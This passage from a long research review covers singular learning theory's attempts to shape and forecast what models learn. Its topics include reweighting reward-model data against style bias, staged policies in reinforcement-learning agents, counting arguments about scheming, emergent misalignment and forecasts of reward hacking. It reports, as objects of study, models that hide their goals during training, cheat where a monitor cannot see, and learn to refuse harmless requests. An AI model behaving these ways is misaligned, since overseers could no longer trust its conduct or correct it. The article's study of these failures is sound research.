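Since both rules have zero training loss, SLT predicts that the posterior will favour the one with the lower λ. λ depends on the training data, so Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise it for one rule more than for the other. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training sequences in 30 trained models, then compared the three models that did best on the excluded sequences with the three that did worst. Two types of invalid sequence stood out, and both rules reject both types. "Almost nested" sequences are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Adding these should raise λ for nesting. "Almost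 equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and in most of them closing brackets outnumber opening ones at some point, as in "))()". Adding these should raise λ for counting.

Wang and Murfet generated about 18,000 almost-nested and 19,000 almost-equal sequences, made several copies of each, and substituted them for other invalid sequences in two new training sets. They trained 100 models on each set:

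| Training data | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested sequences | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal sequences | Fell for both, and most for nesting | 49.7% |

With the almost-nested sequences, all 100 models learned to count. On the original data, the accuracies formed two clusters, with most models counting and some checking nesting. With the almost-equal sequences, more models checked nesting. If every model followed one rule or the other exactly, the mean accuracies imply that about 31 per cent checked nesting on the original data and about half did with the almost-equal sequences.

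This is the best evidence so far that SLT can help to control generalisation. Wang and Murfet changed what models do on unfamiliar inputs by adding only examples on which the two bracket rules agree, and no sequence in their training sets contradicts either rule. By contrast, the obvious remedy in the length-bias example is to add short correct answers, which contradict the length rule.

It is less clear why the intervention worked. The almost-equal sequences were supposed to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, so the mechanism was not the intended one. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a formula that assumes infinitesimal changes. Only about 0.5 per cent of randomly generated sequences are almost nested, and the new training set raised their share of the invalid sequences to more than a third. The new sequences also came from rules that the researchers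 wrote after looking at the most extreme examples, not directly from the pseudo-inverse. The researchers did not test the effect of adding another rare type of sequence chosen without using susceptibilities, so it is hard to say how much the susceptibility measurements contributed.

### Style bias in a real reward model

The length rule has a counterpart in real reward models. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a reward model to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

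RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a good answer and a bad one. Every answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each style of the good answer with each style of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. These fall into three splits: Easy, where the good answer has the more elaborate style; Normal, where the styles match; and Hard, where the bad answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

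Wang and colleagues trained Google's open language model Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on 74,508 comparisons from the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference. The trained model chose the good answer in 87.6 per cent of Easy comparisons but only 42.4 per cent of Hard ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

They then drew 400 samples from the posterior around the trained model and estimated how each training comparison affects the losses on the three splits. Their target was (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss, lowering the Normal loss and lowering the Hard loss. Making the model worse at easy comparisons sounds perverse, but the high Easy score is partly a result of the bias. Each training comparison received the weight

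ρ = 1 + α × (its entry in χ⁺dμ)

where α sets the strength of the intervention and was 250 here. The weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5 per cent of them were negative, and for those comparisons Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight without its sign. Then they trained the reward model again on the reweighted data. The table gives average accuracy over five random seeds, in per cent. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark with its own prompts and answers.

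| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, which means the new model relies less on style but is no better at recognising good answers.

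The averages don't show how much results differed between subjects. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5 to 65.5 per cent, so the advantage of the more elaborate answer disappeared. In code, Hard accuracy was 29.4 per cent and Easy accuracy was 73.2 per cent, almost the same as before.

The fifteen-part target sets separate goals for chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful, with three losses for each. Compared with the three-part target, it produced a smaller gain on Hard but a higher overall score on RM-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the target. It also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the three-part target. This could mean that the weights had begun to fit peculiarities of RM-Bench.

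### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 comparisons

The three-part target greatly reduced accuracy on one kind of RM-Bench prompt, those that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these prompts, the good response is a helpful answer and the bad one is a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the intervention had penalised long answers too broadly, since a helpful answer is usually much longer than a refusal. They found 2,112 comparisons, under 3 per cent of the training data, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. These had an average weight of only 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights, so retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal in those cases. Other comparisons with a similar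 difference in length, but no refusal, had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounted for about 60 per cent of the reduction in weight.

To test the explanation, they reset the weights of these 2,112 comparisons to 1 and retrained. The drop on the Easy comparisons shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points. The overall gain on Hard rose from 14.2 to 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4.

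This is a good example of diagnosis followed by a controlled test. A developer who found the same fault could repair most of it by correcting a small, readable set of examples. However, the researchers came up with the idea of looking at refusals themselves and used the weights to confirm it. The fifteen-part target also avoided the damage, with a drop of only 1.7 points, but the manual correction gave a larger gain on Hard and a smaller drop on RewardBench 2.

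In other parts of the dataset, the method increased the weight of some useful data but reduced the weight of other useful data. With the fifteen-part target, it gave above-average weight to OffsetBias, a set of comparisons designed to counter style bias, without any information about their purpose. It reduced the weight of Magpie Ultra, which mostly lowers the losses on RM-Bench, because that data helps more on Easy than on the other splits. Yet the Magpie Ultra data look reasonable and generally improve the model.

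### Comparison with SteerRM

A competing method, *SteerRM*, reduces style bias without retraining. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They generated 500 answers in two versions, with Markdown and without, and found the ten features most consistently stronger in the Markdown version. Their method sets those features to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer.

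This raised Hard accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points (7.3 on average) across six reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points on average. Wang and colleagues describe a further result of 13.2 points as the method's strongest, which came from a version that used RM-Bench itself to find the features.

But Sun and colleagues also report larger gains. They took the features they had found in one reward model and suppressed them in five others. One of those models gained 14.2 points on Hard, the same as patterning's average, and its overall accuracy rose from 70.5 to 71.1 per cent. Another gained 28.4 points, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5 to 60.0 per cent. Nobody has run SteerRM on the Gemma 2 9B reward model, so there is no direct comparison, but the published figures don't show that patterning is more effective.

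A control experiment by Sun and colleagues shows why a gain on Hard means little without results on the other splits. They subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from a model's internal activity, without using the autoencoder. Hard accuracy on one model rose from 47.3 to 81.5 per cent, while Easy fell from 88.9 to 20.8 and Normal from 74.9 to 54.0. The model was no fairer, because it now preferred plain answers and had lost most of its ability to judge content.

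SteerRM needs much less compute than patterning. Estimating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, and each new target requires another full training run. But SteerRM requires an existing autoencoder for the model family, and someone has to name the unwanted feature and create examples of it. Patterning can start from any benchmark loss, which would help with a bias that people can measure but can't easily describe.

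Better data can achieve far more than either method. A later version of the Skywork project collected 26 million comparisons, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. They list an eight-billion-parameter reward model from that series that scores 86.5 per cent on Hard and 95.0 per cent on Normal.

### Reusing the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, without measuring any new susceptibilities. The table shows the results for the three-part target:

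| Model | Hard before | Hard after | Change on Easy | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5 | 57.6 | −17.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4 | 56.6 | −14.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3 | 57.9 | −16.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6 | 49.4 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

Within the Gemma family, the weights worked about as well on the other models as on the one they came from. So they must reflect something about the data or how this family learns from it, not just accidents of one training run. If the pattern holds for larger models, a developer could measure susceptibilities on a small model and reuse the weights on one that would be too expensive to measure.

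The gain on Llama was 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so it may be due to chance. SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points on a reward model built on the same Llama model, and by 5.7 points on one built on Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma gain was smaller than the 16.0 points from the transferred weights, although the two methods started from different reward models.

### What the tests leave out

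Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from the losses on all of RM-Bench's comparisons, then measured the improvement on the same comparisons. They chose the target and its strength by trying several combinations and looking at the results. RewardBench 2 is independent of the training data and the observables, but they consulted it when making these choices, so they describe it as a validation benchmark rather than a held-out test.

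Reusing RM-Bench is less serious than training on its test items. The items affect the retrained model's training only through the weights, which combine three average losses, so memorising individual items would be difficult. The weights could still fit patterns specific to the benchmark, such as the way the language model GPT-4o rewrote answers into different styles. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by calculating the weights from half the prompts and testing on the other half.

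Wang and colleagues compared patterning with a simple reweighting based only on the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers. The length reweighting raised Hard accuracy to 72.0 per cent but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3 per cent and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. They ran it only once, at a very high strength. A comparison whose preferred answer was longer than usual by one standard deviation received a weight of about −1.5, which is 4.4 standard deviations below the average weight in patterning. They acknowledge that a lower strength might have worked better. Because they tuned the strength of patterning but not that of the length reweighting, the test rules out only a crude length correction.

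The weights are better evidence that patterning does more than correct for length. The correlation between a comparison's weight and its difference in length was only −0.23 for the three-part target and close to zero for the fifteen-part target. But a method can do more than correct for length without using SLT. Wang and colleagues did not calculate weights from a classical influence function or from the plain product of two slopes, which predicted the effects of retraining better than the Bayesian method in Kreer and colleagues' language experiment.

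The paper's sampler settings suggest that the slopes alone might give similar weights. With nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, the loss strongly affects the spread of the draws only where its curvature is above about 50,000/300, or 167. In flatter directions, the pull towards the trained weights dominates, and the covariance is then approximately the product of the slopes divided by γ. The paper reports neither the curvatures nor how far the draws moved from the trained model, so it is unclear how much the posterior's shape contributed.

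Wang and colleagues also note that the sampler has errors that theory does not control, and that the estimates of susceptibility are guaranteed to be unbiased only as the amount of data goes to infinity. They add that the intervention is far too strong for the linear formula. At the strength they used, the formula predicts that the Hard loss will fall by about 2, but a reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of only 0.69, and the loss can't go below zero. They conclude that the formula gives a direction for the change, and that they know only from experiment that this direction is useful at such strength.

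Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, instead of giving the pair a negative weight, also departs from the theory. If the model already scores the preferred answer 3 points higher, the swap produces a gradient about 20 times as large as the negative weight would. The researchers did not use the improved reward model to train a language model, so they have not shown that that model's answers would become shorter or more accurate.

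### Correcting a known bias

Patterning corrected a bias that a benchmark had already measured, rather than forecasting an unknown one. Researchers had known about length bias since the earliest reward models, and RM-Bench's makers designed its comparisons to expose it. The susceptibilities come from samples around a model that has already learned the bias, so the method can't predict the bias before the first training run. The bracket task also required trained models, and Wang and Murfet needed both kinds and used the excluded sequences to tell them apart.

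The method is most useful to a developer who can measure a fault but doesn't know which data cause it. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) to be harder to target than length, because they are harder to separate from real quality. Wang and Murfet propose targets for a model's internal structure, for example that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data. Nobody has tested such a target, and a developer would first have to collect examples of the deception.

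## Forecasting which goal a model will learn

Patterning starts from a model that already has a fault, whereas a forecast has to be made before the fault appears. The forecasts that matter most for alignment are about goals, meaning the outcomes that a system keeps working towards even in unfamiliar situations. Most attempts to forecast goals from theory share the idea that if several goals would produce equally good behaviour in training, the network will probably learn a simple one, which may not be the one the developer intended.

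### Replacing loss with regret

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which provides rewards instead of correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend SLT to this case. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the total reward from one episode, with later rewards counting for less. If R(w) is the average return with parameters w, and R* is the highest average return that any setting achieves, the regret is

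G(w) = R* − R(w)

Regret replaces the loss, but the theory needs two changes before it applies to agents. A posterior is built from probabilities, and a reward isn't a probability, so Elliott and colleagues borrow a rule from control theory that turns a cost into a weight, e^(−cost), and use regret as the cost. An agent also produces its own data, so many of its episodes come from older versions of its policy. They correct for this by reweighting the episodes. If a candidate policy would have taken the recorded actions with probability 0.2 and the old policy took them with probability 0.1, the episode counts double.

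For the resulting posterior they prove a version of the free-energy formula, with n now the number of episodes:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

A simple policy with higher regret than a more complex one can hold most of the posterior weight until n/log n exceeds the difference in their λ values divided by the difference in their regret.

The proof requires that no episode's return can exceed the best expected return from its starting point. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are partly random. For policies that are only locally optimal, Elliott and colleagues need a further condition on the variance, which has to be checked in each case. Forecasts of misaligned goals are usually about these locally optimal policies.

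### A mouse that heads for the corner

The experiment uses a simulated mouse on a grid of 11 by 11 open cells. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward shrinks with every step it takes. The cheese can be anywhere in a fraction α of episodes, and is in the top-left corner in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly.

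With α = 0.6, the agents typically went through three policies. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then they took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese. The estimates of λ come from 25 agents:

| Policy | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
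| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Elliott and colleagues derived two qualitative predictions from the theory. Regret should stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and λ should rise at each drop. Both predictions held. The first is a weak test of the theory, because other researchers had already seen deep reinforcement learning proceed in stages. The second is more specific, though earlier work had found the same pattern in networks trained without rewards.

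The theory did not predict which policies would appear. An earlier study of a similar environment had shown that agents trained only with cheese in the corner go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues also measured λ at the settings where the most runs showed two transitions.

They fitted the timing afterwards. The number of training steps before the agents switched from the first policy to the second was close to

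−180 + 688α + 15h

where h, the effective horizon, grows as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. The equation explains 99.3 per cent of the variation and is never wrong by more than 9.1 per cent. However, its three coefficients come from the same runs that it describes, and none of them comes from λ or the free-energy formula. The sign for α is also awkward. The paper's informal account is that a larger α gives the agent more incentive to leave the first policy, but in the fitted equation raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delays the switch by about 200 steps.

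The estimates of λ also call for some caution. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means the draws' regret was on average about 0.33 higher than the trained agent's. No episode can return more than 1, so these draws performed much worse than the trained agent. If the draws at every stage were about equally bad, λ̂ would rise whenever the trained agent's regret fell, for the same reason that λ̂ mirrored the loss in a language model. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they chose their settings to avoid it.

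### Early policies that differ in kind

Drawing on SLT, Elliott and colleagues use the result to argue that an agent's early policy can follow a different algorithm from its final one and pursue a different outcome. This challenges the common assumption that the early policy is a rough version of the final one, and that any remaining fault comes from too little training. If the run in the paper's main example had stopped at checkpoint 2,000, the developer would have had an agent that heads for the corner.

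The grid experiment only partly supports this. The corner policy already picks up cheese on its way, so the last stage could be an extension of the one before, and the experiment did not examine how the network computes its policy in either stage. The example still shows why a developer can't rely on a rising score to judge an agent's goal.

Much depends on whether the training data ever separate the two goals. With α = 0.6, the corner policy loses reward in many episodes, and enough training removes it. With α = 0, the corner policy earns as much reward as the cheese policy, so more episodes only increase the lead of whichever policy has the lower λ, as more comparisons did for the length rule.

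Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to more worrying goals. An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each. But gaining resources or control might be useful in nearly all of them, and a general policy of doing so might be simpler to represent than many separate strategies. In that case, the posterior could give the general policy more weight even if it earned somewhat less reward. They suggest this as a possibility and have not measured λ for either kind of policy.

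### Counting the goals that would pass training

The idea that good behaviour in training could hide a bad goal predates this work. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) described deceptive alignment. Suppose training produces a model with its own goal, and the model understands that training will alter it if it behaves badly. If its goal concerns what happens later, it has a reason to behave well until training ends.

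In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asked how likely this is. One argument he examined is that a schemer can have many more possible goals than a model that behaves well because it shares its developers' goals. The second kind of model needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training helps with nearly all of them. A related argument is that some of these goals are probably simpler than the intended one, and training favours simple solutions.

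Carlsmith gave more weight to a looser version of the argument and did not convert the count directly into a probability. In this version, so many scheming goals are available that, without some reason, nobody should be confident that training will avoid them all. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed models that are capable of it and trained by ordinary methods.

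Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly lead us to expect that networks never generalise, since most functions that fit a network's training data fail on new data. A count is evidence only if training is about equally likely to reach each item counted, and nobody has shown this for goals. The count also depends on how finely we divide goals.

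Hubinger replied that we should count parameter settings or programs rather than functions, and that simple functions have more implementations. On that count, generalisation is unsurprising and scheming could still be common. Carlsmith's looser argument also holds, because it doesn't require all goals to be equally likely. But Belrose and Pope's main point holds too, because both arguments depend on how much weight training gives to each kind of goal, which the number of goals doesn't determine.

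### Could λ supply the measure?

λ is a natural candidate, because it would replace a count of goals with a volume of parameter settings.

Even a small difference in λ can outweigh a large difference in the number of solutions. Suppose that, after training on one million examples, one million distinct scheming solutions and a single aligned one all have the same loss. If λ is the same for all of them, the scheming solutions together have a million times the weight of the aligned one. But each extra unit of λ divides a solution's weight by n, the number of training examples, which is also a million. If the scheming solutions' λ is higher by 1, the odds are even, and if it is higher by 2, the aligned solution is favoured by a million to one.

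The intuition behind the counting argument can still apply to λ. If a schemer would behave well in training whatever its final goal, the weights that store that goal can change without affecting the loss, which lowers λ. But a schemer also has to recognise that it is in training and work out how to behave, and changing the weights that do this would affect the loss.

To compare the two effects, suppose that 100 weights store the goal and that each constrained weight adds ½ to λ. In the aligned model, the data constrain all 100, which adds 50. In the schemer, those weights are free and add nothing, but the extra reasoning requires constrained weights of its own. If it requires 60, they add 30, and the schemer's λ is lower by 20. If it requires 140, they add 70, and the aligned model's λ is lower by 20. With one million examples, a gap of 20 gives odds of 10¹²⁰ to 1 in favour of the model with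 the lower λ. These weight counts are invented, and the real ones have not been measured.

Measuring them is difficult because researchers would have to build the schemers themselves, and these might have a different λ from schemers that arise naturally. The earlier doubts about the sampler's settings and about whether gradient descent follows the posterior also apply. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether learning coefficients measured during training can predict when a model becomes more or less honest. It also asks whether anyone can define a measurable sign of a concealed goal and forecast the scale at which it appears.

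### An unexpected result

Real scheming models are hard to find, but researchers can reproduce a case in which narrow training changes a model's apparent character. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) writes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that they praised dictators and recommended crimes. Misaligned answers made up 20 per cent of responses to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of responses to a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

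Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a suitable test for theories of generalisation because the training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general", so the data alone don't determine which goal the model learns.

Some people said afterwards that they had expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, quotes a reply by Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors. Before publication, his group had surveyed researchers who did not know the results, and he said that these researchers had not expected them. Such a survey guards against hindsight, but it does not test SLT, since nobody had used the theory to make a forecast.

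### Why the broad lesson wins

The explanation closest to SLT comes from Anna Soligo and colleagues. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises their finding that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets come to represent general misalignment in a similar way. They argue that models become broadly harmful because this general solution is easier to learn than one confined to the training topic, as it is more stable and reaches a lower loss.

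In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way around the general solution. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that fitted the data at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate, which might move the network to a different minimum. The apparent differences between schedules shrank as they used more test questions, and no schedule was clearly better. All the runs may have reached the same minimum, or several minima may all lead to misalignment.

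This fits the free-energy account, in which a solution with both lower loss and lower λ is always favoured. But stability is not the same as λ, and one direct measurement of the geometry counts against the simplest version of the account. If misalignment were easy to learn because the weights could move freely in that direction, the loss there should rise more slowly than a quadratic. Nadaf measured the exponent of this rise in a 14-billion-parameter model. It was 2.001 along the directions in which published misaligned models had moved, and 2.002 along random ones. The method correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial flat direction. The misalignment directions were also about seven times as steep as random ones.

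The measurement comes from one model before fine-tuning, so it does not compare λ for the broad and narrow solutions. But it suggests that if flat directions are the explanation, they must be somewhere else.

Nadaf prefers a different explanation, in which the model treats bad advice as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating. The alternative is that misalignment is a by-product of updates that happen to affect other topics. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects should weaken misalignment if it is a by-product, but strengthen it if the model is inferring an author, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence than bad advice on one. Nadaf found more misalignment with four subjects. In another test, he removed from the model's activity, throughout training, a small set of directions linked to reckless speakers. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per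 cent to zero, but the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either.

There may not be one general solution. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.77 between models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent. A theory that forecasts emergent misalignment would have to account for the format of the data as well as its harmful content.

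Even the effect to be explained is somewhat unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that the difference in response length accounted for much of the apparent cure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates of misalignment change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly.

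### Predicting the change from training statistics

Several groups have looked for a signal during training that comes before the change in behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that the size of the gradient peaks well before a model's behaviour changes, and proposed the peak as an early warning. So far, there is no such evidence that λ̂ changes before behaviour does. To use the gradient peak as an alarm, a developer would still need to know how often it occurs in harmless fine-tuning.

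*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss to derive a law for how safe behaviour declines early in fine-tuning. Under its assumptions, the decline grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the decline by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden failure. The law doesn't determine the size of the decline, which depends on constants that differ between datasets, and it holds only for an initial period whose length the theorem doesn't specify.

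For each test question, Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would shift the model towards a misaligned answer. This forecast correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shift he later measured, up to 375 steps into training. However, it mostly predicts which questions are easy to move in any direction, and a developer can't use it to decide which dataset to avoid. Ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. In the finished models, insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases, and the supposedly harmless educational version in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

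Li, Dai and colleagues predicted which questions a fine-tuned model would answer harmfully. They measured how far the original model's internal activity on each question was from its average activity on the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of answers after fine-tuning was −0.73, so questions closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

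This is a real regularity, and calculating the distance doesn't require a fine-tuned model. However, Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which reduces noise and raises the correlation. They also reported the correlation at the layer where it was strongest, which they could identify only after training, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The method predicts where misalignment will appear, on the assumption that the data will cause it.

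Developers can sometimes watch for misalignment during training rather than predict it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code learned the task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early avoided the damage. With bad medical advice, the misalignment came early and could not be separated from learning the task. Researchers don't yet know what determines which of these happens, and a successful theory should let developers predict it.

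### Forecasts from reading the data

The most systematic attempt at a forecast uses no learning theory. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a particular fault, such as deception, sycophancy or reward hacking. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets to find the answers. They counted a fault as having emerged if the model chose the bad option in multiple-choice questions significantly more often than before, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

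Their forecaster has a language model read the dataset and rate how consistently it pushes towards the fault and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the fault emerged in earlier runs and how often the original model already shows it. To test the forecaster, they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so every test forecast was for a new model and new data.

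Given one case where a fault emerged and one where it didn't, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Leading language models scored between 48 and 65 per cent when asked directly for a forecast. Models asked about their own future behaviour did worse than chance.

A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Faults emerged in about 22 per cent of the test cases, and always forecasting 22 per cent would score 0.172. The forecaster scored 0.134, which is better but still leaves room for improvement. On a test set where faults had emerged in half the cases, it was right 69.7 per cent of the time. If it were equally accurate on cases with and without faults, then among 1,000 cases with a 22 per cent fault rate it would catch about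 153 of the 220 faults and raise about 236 false alarms.

Chen, Lee and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples. Filtering training data with the forecaster improved the models' performance on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The benchmark included no method based on SLT, so it doesn't show that reading the data works better than measuring geometry, but it does provide a baseline for testing SLT methods.

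### Reward hacking in frontier agents

Reward hacking is the most urgent target for such forecasts, because developers already see it. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, argued in a series of public lectures in 2026 (published by Christiano and Wiblin) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

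The broad expectation that agents would exploit flawed rewards doesn't count as an advance forecast, because it doesn't specify a training run, the kind of cheating or how common it would be. Elliott and colleagues argue that training can favour simple but flawed patterns, and connect this with reward hacking, but they make no forecast for any frontier agent. Chen, Lee and colleagues do forecast reward hacking, but only as a change in multiple-choice answers after supervised fine-tuning. One of their questions tests whether a model tells a student to pad a paper with irrelevant references because the student has promised to count them. They have not tested the method on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Elliott and colleagues' theory covers.

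The regret formula offers a possible reason why penalties can backfire. Suppose an honest policy earns an average reward of 0.90, and a policy that cheats only where the monitor can't see earns 0.93. Measured by reward, the cheating policy has lower regret. If its λ is 200 higher than the honest policy's, the honest policy keeps most of the posterior weight at first, but the cheating policy overtakes it at about 75,000 episodes. A preference for simplicity only delays this switch, but a better monitor could prevent it by bringing the cheating policy's reward below 0.90. To forecast the switch, a developer would need to know, before any agent had found a cheating policy, how much that policy could earn.

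## Mathematical guarantees on test error and why they stop short of safety

None of these forecasting methods comes with a proof that its forecasts will hold. Statistical learning theory does offer proofs, but on the narrower question of how much worse a model will do on new examples than on its training examples. These proofs give a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the test error that holds with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. The probability reflects the random sampling of the training data. If many developers each collected a random training set and applied the same bound, it would be wrong for at most 5 per cent of them.

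### Why older bounds failed for deep networks

The older bounds depend on how many different functions a model can represent. One measure of this, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. A good fit to the true labels is unlikely to be luck if the model can fit only a few of the possible labellings, but if it can fit any labelling, a good fit doesn't show that it will do well on new inputs.

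Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that ordinary image networks can fit any labelling of their training data. They randomly assigned one of ten class labels to each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Standard networks still reached zero training error, but they could only guess on new images, so they were wrong about 90 per cent of the time. The same architectures generalised well when trained on the true labels.

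This rules out explanations that rely only on the architecture and the number of training examples. A bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on these must hold for the random labels, where the gap is 90 points, so it must be at least 90 points for the true labels too. For a network with zero training error, it guarantees only that the network will do no worse than guessing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. A useful bound has to take into account which solution the training found.

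### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds do this (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a prior P over parameter settings. Training then produces a distribution Q over settings, which can be concentrated on a single network. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

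test loss ≤ training loss + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

Both losses are averages over Q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes it as measuring how strongly the trained model depends on its training data. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the developer can use any training method.

With one million examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is only 10.6, so the bound depends mostly on KL. If KL is 10,000, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most 0.07. If KL is one million, the bound is 0.71, which is almost useless for a loss that can't exceed 1.

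KL has a concrete meaning when Q is a single network and the prior favours networks with short descriptions. It is then roughly the length of the compressed network in bits, times 0.69. A KL of 10,000 corresponds to a file of 1.8 kilobytes, and a KL of one million to 180 kilobytes. A billion parameters stored at 16 bits each would put the limit at about 74. Developers can therefore get a meaningful guarantee only with far more data or a far shorter description. (SLT's free energy is a close relative: it is the lowest value of n × training loss + KL that any Q can reach.)

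### Compressing language models

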